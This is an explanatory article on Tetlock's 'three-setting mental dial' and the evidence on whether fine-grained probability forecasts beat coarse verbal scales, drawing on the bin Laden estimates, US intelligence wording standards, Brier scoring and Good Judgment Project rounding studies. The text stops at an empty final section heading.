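# Tetlock's three-setting mental dial and fine-grained probability forecasts

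## What the three-setting dial is and where it comes from

The three-setting dial is a metaphor for how most people handle uncertainty. When asked whether something will happen, they answer yes, no or maybe, and they treat every degree of doubt as the same "maybe". The metaphor comes from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), a book about a group of volunteers who forecast world events unusually well. Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has tested experts' predictions since the 1980s, and Gardner is a journalist. In Chapter 6, Tetlock and Gardner argue that the volunteers have far more settings on their dials than most people, and that this is part of why they forecast well.

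*Superforecasting* credits the idea to Amos Tversky, the psychologist who, with Daniel Kahneman, founded the modern study of biases in judgment. Some thirty years before the book, Tversky remarked that most people have only three settings for probabilities: "gonna happen," "not gonna happen," and "maybe". The blog Slate Star Codex quotes the passage in *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*. Tversky's remark was offhand and partly a joke, so the number three is not an experimental result. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class I*, a seminar for the website Edge, Tetlock (2015) said that people sometimes act as though there were three levels of uncertainty and sometimes five or seven.

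The book's explanation for such a crude scale is evolutionary. Knowt's *The Superforecaster's Mindset*, a set of study notes on the chapter, illustrates it with a shadow moving in the long grass. If a lion attack comes easily to mind, fast intuition produces a verdict before slower, deliberate thought has started. Yes means run, maybe means stay alert, and no means relax. Telling a 60 percent chance of a lion from an 80 percent chance would take slow thought and serve no purpose, because the right response to both is to run. Shortform's *Probabilistic Thinking Puts Everything in Percentages*, another summary of the chapter, adds that constant vigilance wears a body down, so our ancestors gained by moving quickly from "maybe" to yes or no. It says people today keep "maybe" for chances of roughly 40 to 60 percent and treat anything higher as yes and anything lower as no.

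This evolutionary story is plausible, but nobody can test it, and it doesn't quite fit the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If a false alarm means a short sprint and a miss means death, a sensible ancestor runs even at a 10 percent chance of a lion. That could explain why the dial has few settings, but not why "maybe" is in the middle.

The chapter's modern examples are better evidence. Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, recalled that when he told policymakers something was 80 percent likely, they took it as certain, and he had to pound the table to make them consider the other 20 percent. They grasped the uncertainty easily only when the odds were near even, say 60 to 40. The journalist David Leonhardt at first took a prediction market's 75 percent chance that a law would be struck down to mean that it would be, and later explained to readers that a 74 percent chance of one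 thing is a 26 percent chance of the other. People misread a 70 percent chance of rain as rain for 70 percent of the day, or over 70 percent of the city. In one study, parents would pay up to three times as much to cut a child's risk of serious illness from 5 percent to zero as to cut it from 10 percent to 5. This result reflects how much people value certainty, not how finely they can judge a chance, but it does suggest that they give special weight to the two ends of the scale.

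The book's alternative follows from a line it quotes from Leon Panetta, director of the CIA in 2011: "Nothing is one hundred percent." If that is right, "yes" and "no" are almost never honest answers, and forecasters have to divide "maybe" into degrees of probability. Tetlock and Gardner's *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, the book's appendix, tells readers to distinguish "as many degrees of doubt as the problem permits but no more". It compares forecasting to poker, where a player who can tell a 55/45 bet from a 45/55 bet has an edge over one who can't.

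### The bin Laden meeting

The book's main example is a White House meeting in early 2011. Intelligence officers believed that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and they told President Obama how likely they thought it was. In Tetlock's Edge seminar, the estimates run from about 35 to 95 percent, with a median of about 75. Chapter 6 puts the median at around 70, based on Mark Bowden's book *The Finish*, but concedes that Bowden's information is sketchy. The appendix gives odds of between three to one and four to one, which is 75 to 80 percent. These differences matter little here, because Obama's answer was well below both medians and the appendix's odds. "This is fifty-fifty," he said, comparing it to a coin flip.

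Bowden sided with President Obama. After its confident but mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons, the CIA set up an elaborate procedure for weighing certainty, which Bowden found almost comical. Obama later told him that the procedure had produced "not more certainty but more confusion".

Knowt lists three readings from the chapter of what Obama meant. He may have meant it literally, in which case he made up a number and ignored what his advisers had told him. He may have meant only "I'm not sure". The book treats this as reasonable, because an executive who has already decided that any substantial chance of finding bin Laden justifies a raid has no use for the difference between 50 and 75 percent. Or the spread of estimates may have bothered him, so he fell back on what probability theorists call an ignorance prior, the equal odds a person gives to two possibilities when he knows nothing that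 favours either. The book is more critical of this response, because Obama did know something.

Tetlock used a thought experiment to show a further problem with the third reading. Suppose every adviser tells the president 75 percent, but each has seen different evidence: satellite pictures, broken codes, reports from spies, or phone data. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist in the audience, said the president's own estimate should be higher than 75 percent. Tetlock agreed, though how much higher depends on how far the evidence overlaps. Each adviser would presumably have been more confident after seeing what the others had. Tetlock's team included this adjustment in its statistics and called it "extremizing", which means pushing a crowd's pooled forecast away from 50 percent. The real advisers disagreed with one another, so the thought experiment doesn't apply exactly, but disagreement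 among people with different information is still a poor reason to fall back to even odds.

Tetlock then applied the same numbers to a basketball game. Obama is watching Duke play Ohio State with friends, whose estimates of Duke's chance of winning range from 35 to 95 percent, centred on 75. Tetlock thinks Obama would put the odds at three to one for Duke rather than call it 50-50. This is an untested guess about one man, though a believable one given how closely Obama followed college basketball. The lion story explains the crude dial by how human minds work, but the basketball example suggests that people can think in fine grades. They hold back when they believe the subject doesn't allow it or their colleagues would find it improper. That should be much easier to fix, because it requires a change in custom rather than ability.

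In the film *Zero Dark Thirty*, the fictional Panetta demands a yes or no from the analysts and is impressed by the heroine, who says she is 100 percent sure, then lowers her estimate to 95 to calm the room. According to the book, the real Panetta welcomed estimates ranging from 30 to 90 percent as a sign that people were thinking for themselves. The book calls the heroine's certainty unreasonable, even though bin Laden was there. *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class II* (Tetlock, 2015), the second Edge class, points out that the compound could have held a different terrorist or a paranoid businessman.

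### Vague words and official scales

The president at least heard numbers before the Abbottabad raid, but John F. Kennedy heard none before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. Kennedy had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess the CIA's plan to land a force of Cuban exiles and topple Fidel Castro. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the chiefs agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30 percent. (Tetlock and Gardner give the odds as 3 to 1 against, or 25 percent.) But they wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, said he expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. In 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

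The people who write such phrases don't agree on what they mean either. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind, which startled a State Department official who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked his own analysts, who had all approved the wording without knowing that they disagreed about its meaning. One meant 80 percent, another meant 20, and the rest fell in between. On a three-setting dial, they would all have chosen "maybe".

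American intelligence agencies have since tried to pin the words down. Tetlock describes a five-point scale of verbal labels, then a seven-point one, then a seven-point one with numbers attached. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the 2015 rule that added the numbers, allows two sets of terms:

| Terms | Range |
|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
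| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

These terms are called words of estimative probability. The scale has no setting for a flat yes or no, but its steps are so wide that an analyst who estimates 56 percent and another who estimates 79 percent both write "likely".

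Friedman and colleagues found a simple way to compare this scale with the others in use. They count the bins, meaning the segments into which a way of speaking divides the line from 0 to 100 percent:

- Estimative verbs such as "we assess" or "we judge" make two bins. They tell the reader that a claim is uncertain and probably true, and little else.
- Confidence levels (low, moderate, high) make three.
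- Words of estimative probability make seven.
- Whole percentages make 101, counting both 0 and 100.

Strictly speaking, confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is, and probability describes how likely the thing is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. In practice, analysts blur the two. The 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election included a guide to the seven-step scale, but its key judgments used none of those terms. The CIA and the FBI expressed "high confidence", and the National Security Agency "moderate confidence", that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and readers had to guess what probability each phrase meant.

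The seven-step scale is based on the assumption that analysts can't reliably distinguish more than seven degrees of likelihood, and the reluctance to use numbers comes from a worry about false precision. Both are claims about what forecasters can do, so a large enough set of scored forecasts can test them.

### The Good Judgment Project and how it kept score

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament among research teams from 2011 to 2015. The teams forecast questions with definite answers and deadlines, such as who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election, whether China's growth would pass a certain rate in a given quarter, and whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon before a certain date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment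 Project (GJP). They recruited volunteers over the internet and had them enter numerical probabilities, which they could revise as news came in. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), some 2,800 people signed up, and Tetlock called the top sixty, about 2 percent, superforecasters.

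IARPA hoped a team would beat the simple average of a crowd's forecasts by 20 percent in the first year and 50 percent in the fourth. The GJP passed the fourth-year target in the first year, and IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. Tetlock credits better recruits, teamwork, training and the extremizing formula, and says some of the rivals were badly managed. He treats fine-grained use of the probability scale as one mark of a good recruit. We can't conclude from the victory alone that fine-grained forecasts help, because many other factors contributed to it.

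Forecasting accuracy has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70 percent, about 70 percent should occur. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have either without the other. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Someone who gives 60 percent to every event that then happens and 40 percent to every event that doesn't has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. The three-setting dial limits discrimination most directly, because someone using it can sort events into at most three groups.

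The Brier score combines the two in one number. For each question, it is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60 percent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst, and answering 50 percent every time earns 0.25.

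Some GJP papers, and *Superforecasting* itself, add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes. This doubles every score, so their scale runs from 0 to 2 and always guessing fifty-fifty scores 0.5. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, for example, gives a score of 0.32, equivalent to 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale, for someone who is always 80 percent confident and right 80 percent of the time.

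IARPA's tournament used the Brier score because it rewards honesty, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster can't change. The second is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

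The same formula can measure how much a coarse dial worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose the 75 percent estimate from the bin Laden meeting was right. Reporting 75 percent gives an expected score of 0.1875, while reporting either fifty-fifty or a flat yes gives 0.25, which is a third worse. Small roundings matter much less because the penalty grows with the square of the error. Saying 70 percent instead of 75 adds 0.0025 to the expected score, and saying 74 adds 0.0001, so it takes a great many forecasts before the last digit makes a visible difference.

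## The case for coarse terms and the case for fine numbers

People who defend coarse terms mostly accept that some events are more likely than others, but they doubt that anyone can measure the difference finely in world politics. They also worry about what happens when analysts write as if they could. Mark Lowenthal, a former assistant director of central intelligence, raised the doubt in a textbook that Friedman and colleagues call arguably the most important in intelligence studies. He asked what, "beyond greater conviction", separates odds of 6 in 10 from 7 in 10. In his view, the analyst is still relying on gut feeling, and the number hides this from the policymaker.

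The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies' joint estimates, gave a similar reason for preferring words. In a note on language in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *The Terrorist Threat to the US Homeland* (2007), it wrote that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". It reserved "may be" and "suggest" for cases where the evidence was too thin to support any judgment of likelihood, something a percentage alone can't express. But it also used "we cannot rule out" for unlikely events that would have serious consequences, which mixes up how likely an event is with how serious it would be.

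John Maynard Keynes argued that some events have no calculable probability. In "The General Theory of Employment" (1937), he contrasted roulette, life expectancy and even the weather with the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. About the war and the copper price, he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had weighed the probabilities. In practice, they assume that the present will continue, trust current prices and copy one another.

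Keynes's argument is strongest for the distant future, and most of his examples lie decades ahead, whereas the GJP asked mainly about the coming months. Someone could agree with him about the price of copper decades from now and still estimate the probability of a North Korean nuclear test by December. His remark about action also weakens his argument, because whoever opens a copper mine is betting that the price will probably be high enough, even if they refuse to write down a probability.

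Thomas Fingar, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, thinks strategic analysis should identify the main developments, what drives them and what signs would show a change of course, rather than aim at prediction. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an early draft of the 2018 study, quotes him on this. Such analysis is useful, but a policymaker deciding whether to act on it still needs some idea of how likely each course is.

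Another argument for coarse terms is that they can curb overconfidence. An analyst who is nearly sure of something may start at 100 percent and come down only to 95. The same analyst, choosing from the official list, may settle on "very likely", which covers chances as low as 80 percent. If the true chance is 75 percent, a forecast of 95 percent adds (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.04 to the expected Brier score. Rounding that forecast to 83.3 percent, the middle of the top third of the scale, reduces the penalty to about 0.007. If most forecasters are overconfident, rounding should therefore improve their scores on average.

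Some practitioners still defend coarse terms. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former US analyst proposes cutting the official seven categories to four. The analyst has written or edited thousands of assessments and makes the fair practical complaint that only a tiny share used the official scale. The analyst also argues that four categories would be more accurate, because nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. But most of the official categories are already 10 to 25 points wide, and a wider category is right more often only because it commits the analyst to less.

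### What rounding costs

The Brier score penalizes rounding. Reporting *q* when the true probability is *p* adds (*p* − *q*)² to the unavoidable expected score of *p*(1 − *p*).

Take a scale with three equal bins, whose middles are 16.7, 50 and 83.3 percent:

| True probability | Reported | Score if exact | Score if rounded | Worse by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 50% | 0.2436 | 0.2500 | 2.6% |
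| 1% | 16.7% | 0.0099 | 0.0344 | 248% |

The 248 percent loss is a rise of only 0.025 in the score, about four times the rise in the 42 percent case. The percentage is so large because an accurate forecast of a very unlikely event has a score close to zero. Percentage losses can therefore exaggerate the harm of rounding near the ends of the scale. But a rise of 0.025 hardly reflects the practical difference between a 1 percent and a 17 percent chance of a reactor accident, which call for very different precautions.

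The formula also gives the average penalty for rounding. If true probabilities are spread evenly across the scale, rounding within a bin of width *w* adds an average of *w*²/12 to the score, and the part of the score that no forecaster can avoid averages 1/6. With *n* equal bins, *w* is 1/*n*, so rounding worsens the average score by a fraction of 1/(2*n*²). That is 12.5 percent for two bins, 5.6 percent for three, 1 percent for seven and 0.005 percent for a hundred. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few extra settings on the dial. These figures assume the forecaster knows the true probabilities. Nobody does, so they are only a guide to how much rounding worsens real forecasters' scores.

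Lowenthal's question can be answered by checking an analyst's forecasts against what happened. If 60 percent of the analyst's 6-in-10 events happen, and 70 percent of the 7-in-10 events, then the analyst's greater conviction carries information. In that case, saying 60 percent for the second group would worsen the expected score by about 5 percent. If both groups of events happen equally often, Lowenthal is right about that analyst. The numbers may well come from gut feeling, but they could still be accurate.

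### What numbers make possible

Numerical forecasts can also be scored. Tetlock told the Edge seminar that people take "could" or "might" to mean anything from about 10 to 85 percent. In the 1990s, the columnist Thomas Friedman warned that expanding NATO eastward could set off a nationalist backlash in Russia. Nobody can score a forecast like that, so nobody knows how good a forecaster he is. Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska, gave probabilities on hundreds of GJP questions and proved to be a superforecaster. Tetlock and Gardner invited well-known pundits to compete, but more than 90 percent declined. Without scores, forecasters also have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

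Numbers can also expose disagreements. Before the Abbottabad raid, the CIA first told President Obama there was a "strong possibility" that bin Laden was in the compound. According to Friedman and colleagues, Obama pressed for something more definite. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, then said 60 percent, and another CIA official said 95. The phrase "strong possibility" had covered both estimates. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence, while the counterterrorism staff's successes had made them more confident.

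A decision can also depend on a threshold inside a bin. Suppose a precaution costs $60,000 and would prevent a loss of $100,000. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 60 percent. On the official scale, "likely" runs from 55 to 80 percent, so a buyer told only that the loss is "likely" can't tell whether to buy it. The problem gets worse when a plan needs several things to go right. If hostages are "likely" to be in a building, and soldiers are "very likely" to free them if they are, the chance of success could be anywhere from 44 to 76 percent. With estimates of 65 and 80 percent, the chance is 52 percent.

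Some analysts fear that an exact figure makes it easier for policymakers to blame them when things go wrong. Jeffrey Friedman argues, according to the CIA's review of his book (*Review War and Chance*), that in past intelligence failures analysts drew blame as often for not dealing seriously with uncertainty as for being specific about it.

### Whether readers put too much trust in numbers

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the worry about false rigour. They ran two experiments with 407 national security officials on advanced military courses, most of them officers around the rank of colonel, and 3,017 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

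In the first experiment, participants read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some, chosen at random, saw the analysts' judgments in official words, and the others saw them as percentages. In one version of the hostage story, for instance, some read that it was "likely" that the hostages were at a compound in Syria, and others read that the chance was 65 percent. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

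Friedman and colleagues found no evidence that percentages create an illusion of rigour, which should make people keener to act and less willing to wait. Online participants' support for acting was 0.45 points lower on average when they saw numbers. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage story, average support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. For the other 208 officials, who read all three stories, the format made no clear difference to support for acting.

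It is less certain that numbers made anyone more careful, because the participants who saw words may have pictured a safer mission. In the hostage story, one group read that harm to civilians was "unlikely", while the other read that the risk was 35 percent. But in an earlier review that Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent. If the participants did too, the two groups were judging raids with different risks. That would weaken the evidence about caution, but it would also count against using words, because readers would have misunderstood the analysts even with a chart of the terms in front of them.

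### Whether people judge worse in numbers

The second experiment supports the critics of numbers. Participants estimated how likely each of thirty-five statements was to be true. Thirty were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of Syria within six months. Some participants answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. To compare the two kinds of answer fairly, Friedman and colleagues sorted the percentages into the same seven groups and gave every answer in a group the same value.

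People who answered in numbers had worse Brier scores than people who answered in words, by 14 percent among the officials and 11 percent online. They used the ends of the scale more, and this excess certainty accounted for the gap, as expected from the overconfidence argument. The officials' numerical answers were on average 26 points from 50 percent, compared with 19 points for answers in words.

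Other ways of translating the words shrank the gap, to as little as 6 percent among officials and 4 percent online, but did not eliminate it. However, people may avoid "remote" because they think it means something more extreme than its official range. If so, some of the apparent restraint comes from misunderstanding the scale rather than from better judgment.

Friedman and colleagues stress that the weakest assessors accounted for most of the gap. Without the worst-scoring quarter, it fell to 5 percent among officials, and in the better-scoring half it was no longer statistically significant. This is weaker evidence for optimism than it seems, because removing the worst scorers would shrink almost any gap in scores. Evidence from outside the experiment is better. The GJP's hour of training reduced overconfidence, and a study of Canadian intelligence forecasts found the analysts underconfident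 on the whole.

The experiment shows that asking untrained people for a number can make them too certain. It can't show whether fine digits carry information, because the scoring removed them. Friedman and colleagues favour numbers despite the overconfidence, though they say precision is no "free lunch". Using words also takes effort. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which told its analysts in 2015 that it did not condone percentages, has a system with thirty-four terms to memorise.

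### How to show that a number is shaky

You can't tell from a probability how much evidence lies behind it. President Obama complained that the bin Laden estimates "disguised uncertainty". You might give a 50 percent chance both to a coin landing heads and to it now being morning in a town you have never heard of, but a few seconds online would move only the second estimate close to 0 or 100.

Many people signal this kind of doubt by rounding. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about forecasting, thinks this is a mistake. Suppose his best guess is a 12 percent chance of famine in South Sudan this year. If he rounds it to 10, anyone who uses the figure in a later calculation starts with a number that is a sixth too low. A listener who hears "roughly 10 percent" also can't tell whether he has ruled out 30 percent.

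Lewis proposes keeping the 12 percent and stating its resilience, meaning how little it is likely to move with more thought or evidence. A forecaster might say "12 percent, but with another five hours' work I'd expect to move by 6 points". He can estimate the size of the move but not its direction, because if he expected the figure to go up on average, he should raise it now. He can also compare himself with a better judge, for example by giving a range that he is 95 percent sure would contain the typical superforecaster's answer. He can check both statements later, at least in part, and so learn to make them well.

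The main objection is that listeners may remember the 12 percent and forget the rest. In ordinary talk, an exact figure suggests that the speaker has good grounds for it, so a stranger who hears that figure may take the speaker for an expert. The 2017 experiments don't settle this, because they compared words with round figures such as 65 and 80 percent, not round figures with exact ones. Lewis accepts that such detail is often not worth giving, as when someone going into town just says they'll be back in a quarter of an hour.

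*Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) gives "65% to 85%" and "75% plus or minus 10%" as examples of ranges. The second includes a central figure that a reader can act on and a judge can score, while the first leaves them to guess that figure, though most would probably pick the middle. People also mean different things by a range. It might show where the forecaster expects their estimate to end up after more thought, or how far a group of advisers disagree.

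Some philosophers think a range can be more than shorthand. When the evidence is thin, they argue, a rational belief is a set of probabilities, and the believer needn't pick one. If the evidence doesn't support 37 percent over 38, believing exactly 37 is more precise than the evidence justifies. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) contains a well-known objection. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same event, one after the other. With the first, you lose $10 if the event happens and win $15 if it doesn't. With the second, you win $15 if it happens and lose $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But if your probabilities run from 10 to 80 percent, neither bet is clearly good by itself, so you may turn down both. Defenders of the view have proposed extra decision rules to avoid this, which a forecaster with a single number doesn't need.

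### Where Tetlock stops

Tetlock doesn't think every question deserves a fine-grained answer. His handout for the Edge seminar listed questions on which people struggle to judge probabilities. The first was whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the Milky Way. Tetlock put the chance "somewhere between .0001 and .9999", which amounts to a "maybe". He doubted that he could do much better, but thought the answer might become more precise as astronomers found more habitable planets and perhaps signs of oxygen in their atmospheres.

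His advice to forecasters has the same limit. *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, a summary from Good Judgment, the company he co-founded, tells readers to skip both easy "clocklike" questions and impenetrable "cloud-like" ones. The terms come from the philosopher Karl Popper, who placed social events on a line between orderly clocks and disorderly clouds. The full text of the *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* adds that failing to try to predict the predictable is also a mistake, and asks readers which mistake would be worse in their situation.

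Lowenthal could accept Tetlock's rule that forecasters should use only as many degrees of doubt as the problem permits. But he and Tetlock disagree about how many degrees world politics permits, and forecasters can't work that out in advance from the rule. They have to learn it from their scores on similar questions, which they can't yet do for questions about life on other planets because nobody has a record of scored forecasts on that subject.

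## What the Good Judgment Project's forecasts show

*Superforecasting*, in a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, reports that forecasters who stuck to multiples of ten were less accurate than those who used multiples of five, who were in turn less accurate than those who used single percentages. Barbara Mellers then rounded the forecasts and scored them again, and superforecasters lost accuracy "in response to even the smallest-scale rounding".

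The first claim is only a correlation. A forecaster who reads more news before answering may be more accurate and also feel justified in saying 37 percent. An Econlib reader suggested another explanation, which is that averaging other people's estimates produces numbers like 37, and such averages tend to be accurate. Neither explanation implies that the same forecaster would be less accurate if they rounded to 35 or 40. The correlation also might not last, since bad forecasters could start quoting decimals to sound credible.

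GJP volunteers could enter any percentage. Friedman and colleagues (2018) found that 49 percent of forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25 percent were multiples of five. The remaining quarter or so were finer. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) counted the different values each person used in a year. The average was 22 in the second year and 30 in the third and fourth, while someone who used only multiples of five would have 21 available. They also found that superforecasters tended to give finer numbers than other volunteers. Volunteers typically used far more than three settings, or seven, and rounding their forecasts tests whether the extra settings carried information.

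### What rounding did to the scores

Friedman and colleagues ran the largest version of this test. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, leaving out anyone with fewer than 25 forecasts in a year. They rounded each forecast to the middle of its bin, on scales with two, three and seven bins, and recalculated the Brier scores. The rounding loss is the percentage by which the score got worse.

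Friedman and colleagues calculated a group's loss on each question and treated the 380 questions as their sample. Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so counting each forecast as separate evidence would have made the results look far too certain.

| Bins | All forecasters, mean loss | All forecasters, median loss | Superforecasters, mean loss | Superforecasters, median loss |
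|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| 7, equal widths | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| 7, official 2015 widths | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |

(For superforecasters at seven equal bins, the 2019 chapter prints a mean of 10.4 percent. This is probably a misprint, because Mellers, in *Returns to Precision*, a set of slides, also gives 40.4.)

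Even the weakest group, untrained volunteers working alone, had a mean loss of 15 percent when their forecasts were rounded to two bins and 5.9 percent with three. For forecasters as a whole, the mean losses are about twice what the formula for rounding loss predicts for a perfect forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly, probably because real forecasts cluster at the ends of the scale, where scores are low before rounding. About 19 percent of the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 percent.

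Low starting scores also explain the very large figures for superforecasters. Their mean loss of 236 percent is an average of percentages from separate questions, and on many of those questions they were nearly perfect to begin with. If they all say 2 percent and the event doesn't happen, rounding to 16.7 percent raises their score from 0.0004 to 0.0278, a loss of about 6,800 percent. One such question among 380 adds 18 percentage points to the mean loss. Their overall score did not rise by 236 percent, which would have taken it from 0.093 to 0.31, worse than answering 50 percent every time.

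The medians are a better guide, though they also have different baselines. The median score was 0.032 for superforecasters and 0.121 for everyone. Very roughly, using three bins worsened scores on a typical question by 0.018 for superforecasters and 0.009 for everyone else. The best forecasters therefore lose about twice as much, rather than twenty times as much.

The last two rows of the table both have seven bins but very different losses, so where the bins lie can matter as much as how many there are. The official scale has narrow bins at the ends, so it moves a forecast of 2 percent to about 3, while seven equal bins move it to about 7. This leaves the official scale with wide bins for "likely" and "unlikely", but superforecasters still lose much less with it than with equal bins.

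These results count against the three-setting dial, but only mildly against the official scale. An intelligence agency could reasonably accept a loss of less than 1 percent. Friedman and colleagues reply that agencies make so many judgments that small losses add up, and that nobody knows in advance which decision will depend on a few percentage points. They also note that the scale hurts the most accurate forecasters most, and those are the people an agency would most want to hear from.

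### Where on the scale rounding helps

Rounding did not always worsen scores. Friedman and colleagues also measured the loss from rounding in each of seven equal parts of the scale. Among all forecasters, the mean loss was 1.3 percent in the middle part, around 50 percent, and 4.3 percent for forecasts of roughly 15 to 28 percent. For the most extreme forecasts, below about 14 percent or above 86, the mean loss was 3.4 percent, but rounding improved the median score by 0.5 percent.

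Overconfidence explains the improvement. The effect was larger when Friedman and colleagues switched to logarithmic scoring, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. This rule heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. The penalty is infinite for wrong forecasts of 0 or 100 percent, so they changed those forecasts to 1 and 99 percent. With logarithmic scoring, rounding improved the median score for extreme forecasts by 7.5 percent.

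By contrast, rounding superforecasters' extreme forecasts worsened the Brier score by 32.2 percent at the median, so when they said 3 percent rather than 7, they usually had good reason. An ordinary forecaster's 3 percent deserves more suspicion. The overconfidence argument for coarse terms is therefore right about ordinary forecasters' extreme forecasts, but coarse terms made their other forecasts worse.

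### How many settings a forecaster can use

In their 2015 draft, Friedman and colleagues expected each additional bin to help less than the one before, but they saw no theoretical reason for the benefit to become negligible at any particular number of bins. To look for such a number in the data, they rounded each person's forecasts into more and more bins and recorded the smallest number of bins at which the median loss from rounding was no longer statistically significant.

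In the 2018 study, this threshold averaged 11.3 bins for superforecasters, with a standard deviation of 5.6. For ordinary forecasters, the nearest equivalent is the constant in a regression, 3.64, which is the predicted threshold for a man of average age and accuracy who never became a superforecaster. The threshold also depends on how many forecasts a person made, so although 3.64 is close to Tversky's three settings, it doesn't mean that ordinary forecasters can distinguish only between three and four grades of "maybe".

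With few forecasts, luck easily hides the small loss from rounding. Rounding a correct 75 percent to 70 worsens the score by only 0.0025 on average, but on any one question it either worsens the score by 0.0275 or improves it by 0.0725. It would take about 1,200 independent forecasts of this kind for the average loss to be two standard errors above zero. Rounding 75 to 74 would take about 30,000. Hardly anyone answers that many questions, so a test on one person's record will miss most of the value of fine digits, even if those digits are perfectly accurate.

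Friedman and colleagues found that people who answered more questions had higher thresholds, but they couldn't tell how much of the difference came from practice and how much from the larger sample. Answering one standard deviation more questions was associated with 1.15 more bins, and being one standard deviation more accurate with about 1.6 more. Training added about two-thirds of a bin and teamwork about 0.4. Both effects are small, but they are the best evidence that people can learn to make finer distinctions, because the GJP assigned training and teams at random.

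Education, numeracy, abstract reasoning and several measures of thinking style did not help predict a forecaster's threshold once accuracy was taken into account. Friedman and colleagues conclude that people don't have to be good with numbers to make fine judgments. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Mellers and colleagues report in the 2019 chapter that the better forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and numeracy. These traits may therefore raise the threshold by making people more accurate. The volunteers were also unusually well educated, which makes any effect of education harder to detect.

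A habit of giving finer numbers didn't predict the threshold either. Friedman and colleagues measured this habit as the share of a person's forecasts that were not multiples of ten, and they had expected it to matter. Its estimated effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant after they controlled for accuracy, practice, training and teamwork. The book's correlation alone is therefore a poor basis for advice. A forecaster who switches from 40 percent to 41 without learning anything new has no reason to expect a better score.

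### The dispute over the last digit

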